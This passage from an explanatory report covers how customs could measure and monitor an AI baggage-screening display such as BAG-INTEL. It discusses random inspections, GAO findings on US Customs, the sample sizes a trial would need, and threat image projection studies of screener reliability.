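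This limit is on the share of released bags that are loaded, which is easily confused with the share of loaded bags that the system misses. If the system releases 9,266 bags, a limit of 1 in 1,000 still allows about nine misses. If officers open all the flagged bags and find contraband in 38, then at most about 47 bags were loaded, and the system's hit rate is at least about 80%. The detector in the earlier example would probably fail this test, because 1 in 740 of its unflagged bags is loaded, so 3,000 inspections would find about four.

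At 5 minutes each, 3,000 inspections take 250 hours of work. Spread out at one per hour for 12 hours a day, they take 250 days, and the software, the routes and the goods may all change in that time. The limit also assumes that searches find all contraband. If they find only 90%, the limit rises to about 1.1 in 1,000.

#### What happened when US Customs tried it

US Customs began a programme of random inspections in 1995, and by fiscal year 1997 it was running at 20 airports that each handled about a million passengers a year. The programme was meant to compare the violations that officers found in random and targeted inspections, as the General Accounting Office (GAO) explained in *Customs and INS* (2001). Customs can use the random inspections to estimate total violations, then work out what share its targeted inspections catch.

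Suppose officers open 2,000 arriving bags at random and find contraband in 10. That suggests about 50 bags with contraband in every 10,000. If targeted inspections find 17 of those 50, officers catch about 34%. But with only 10 random finds, the true number per 10,000 could be anywhere from about 24 to 92, so the share caught could be anywhere from 18% to 71%. Customs would need several times as many random inspections to tell whether a new display had increased that share.

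GAO found that inspectors in the American programme did not always follow the rules for choosing the sample or search as thoroughly as required, so the statistics may have been unreliable. An officer with a queue of flagged bags has little reason to spend 5 minutes on one that is almost certainly clean. The system should therefore choose the random bags itself and, if possible, not show the officer searching a bag whether it was chosen at random.

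US customs uses a similar measure at land borders, where it estimates the share of major violations in private vehicles that its officers intercept. According to a later GAO report, the agency's target for this rate was below the rate it had already reported for each fiscal year from 2015 to 2018. A target that low can't reveal a problem until performance has fallen a long way.

### Limited live use and BAG-INTEL's targets

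In limited live use, some officers work with the display and customs compares their results with ordinary practice. Customs should choose at random which shifts use the display, because comparing a winter without it to a summer with it would also include the effect of the holiday season. Officers will remember what they learned from the display when they work shifts without it, so comparing separate teams may give a more accurate result.

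Such a trial could check BAG-INTEL's three targets: the 20% rise in detections and 20% cut in customs staff mentioned earlier, and the improvement of at least 20% in passenger flow listed on CORDIS. Together, the first two targets are more ambitious than they sound, because making 20% more finds with 20% less staff time means making 50% more finds per hour of work.

The detection target also needs a definition. It could be the number of finds, which would rise if more people smuggled, even if the display didn't help, or the share of contraband that officers catch, which customs can't know without random inspections. A count also gives a packet of undeclared cigarettes the same weight as a suitcase of cocaine, so results should be reported separately for each kind of goods.

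Showing a 20% increase in finds takes a lot of bags. If officers make 100 finds with the old arrangement and 120 with the new one, the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true increase of 20%, customs needs enough bags to produce about 430 finds under the old arrangement, and the same number of bags under the new one. If officers now find contraband in 20 of every 10,000 arriving bags, each arrangement needs 215,000 bags, which takes about a month at 600 bags per hour for 12 hours a day. A demonstration lasting a few days can show that the cameras, scanner and screen work together, but it is too short to show that the target has been met.

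According to CORDIS, the partners left most tests with realistic data, including the airport demonstrations, for the second half of the project. The public results CORDIS listed in 2026 were plans, requirements and papers on methods, with no figures from an airport. Martel had announced a final evaluation for August. As of early December 2026, the partners do not appear to have published any results from it, so there is no public evidence yet on whether BAG-INTEL met any of the three targets.

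### Monitoring with inserted images

Once all officers use the display, customs has to watch for gradual changes. If correct alarms fell by half, from about 38 to 19 in 10,000 bags, officers who open every flagged bag would probably notice within two days. But a drop in finds of a rare kind of goods, from two a month to one, could take a year to distinguish from chance. Running the same stored images through every new version of the software would immediately show whether an update had made it worse at recognising those goods.

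Officers' performance can change too. Airports track this with threat image projection, which inserts test images into scans and records which ones each screener reports. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest analysis, covering 1,199,838 inserted images and 728 screeners of cabin baggage at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to insert an item into 2.9% of scans.

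Some inserted items are much easier to spot than others, so a screener's hit rate depends partly on which ones they happen to get. To find out how much, the researchers split each screener's results into two halves and checked whether screeners who did well in one half also did well in the other. From this they calculated reliability, the share of the variation in hit rates that reflects real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but a decision about one person, such as sending them for extra training, needs at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

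| Reliability | Inserted images needed per screener, on average | Range over eight half-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 93 to 189 |
| 0.8 | 214 | 159 to 324 |
| 0.9 | 481 | 357 to 728 |

Scores generally rose over the four years because screeners found more of the items. They may have improved at the task or become familiar with the images. When nearly everyone scores above 90%, the scores barely distinguish good screeners from average ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average approaches 90%.

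Screeners who find more of the inserted items also tend to find more real ones. The airport ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose hit rate on inserted images was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise 79% to about 85%. But screeners found more of the inserted items than of the real ones, so the hit rate on inserted images is better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real items they will find.

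The images' appearance may explain part of that gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 inserted images from 14 machines. They saw an unrealistic situation in 26% of the images and visual flaws in 24%, such as an item that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. About a third of the images had at least one problem. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws could score well without getting better at finding prohibited items.

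#### Could customs use it?

Customs could use the method for officers who review images in a back room. In the earlier example, each officer sees about 15 flagged images per hour. If 2.9% of them had an inserted item, an officer would need about 7 weeks of full-time work to reach 125 items, 13 weeks to reach 214, and more than half a year to reach 481. Quarterly results for a group are therefore realistic, but judging an individual officer can take months. Measuring separate hit rates for drugs, tobacco and dried animals would take several times as long. These figures assume that customs officers differ from each other about as much as the screeners did.

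The stored images would have to show the goods customs looks for. The airport's two sets had about 1,000 images each, mostly of bombs. Customs would need scans of seized goods from several angles, and new ones every year.

Inserted images could also test the display itself. If the system has framed a harmless object, inserting an item elsewhere in the bag would test whether the officer searches the rest of the image. If the item is inserted before the detector processes the image, and the detector frames it, officers' answers would show how readily they dismiss a correct alarm. Nobody seems to have tried either test with customs officers.

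The method measures hits but not false alarms. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate because airport screeners also rejected bags for ordinary reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. Using stored scans of whole bags, some with a target item and some without, would solve this and look more realistic. This would work in a back room, but an officer at the exit would notice that no bag in front of them matches the one on the screen.

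Customs would still need covert tests, in which a colleague travels with a test suitcase, because inserted images only test how well someone reads a scan. A test suitcase also shows whether the cameras recognise it at the exit, whether the alarm reaches the right officer in time, and whether the officer who opens the suitcase finds what is in it.
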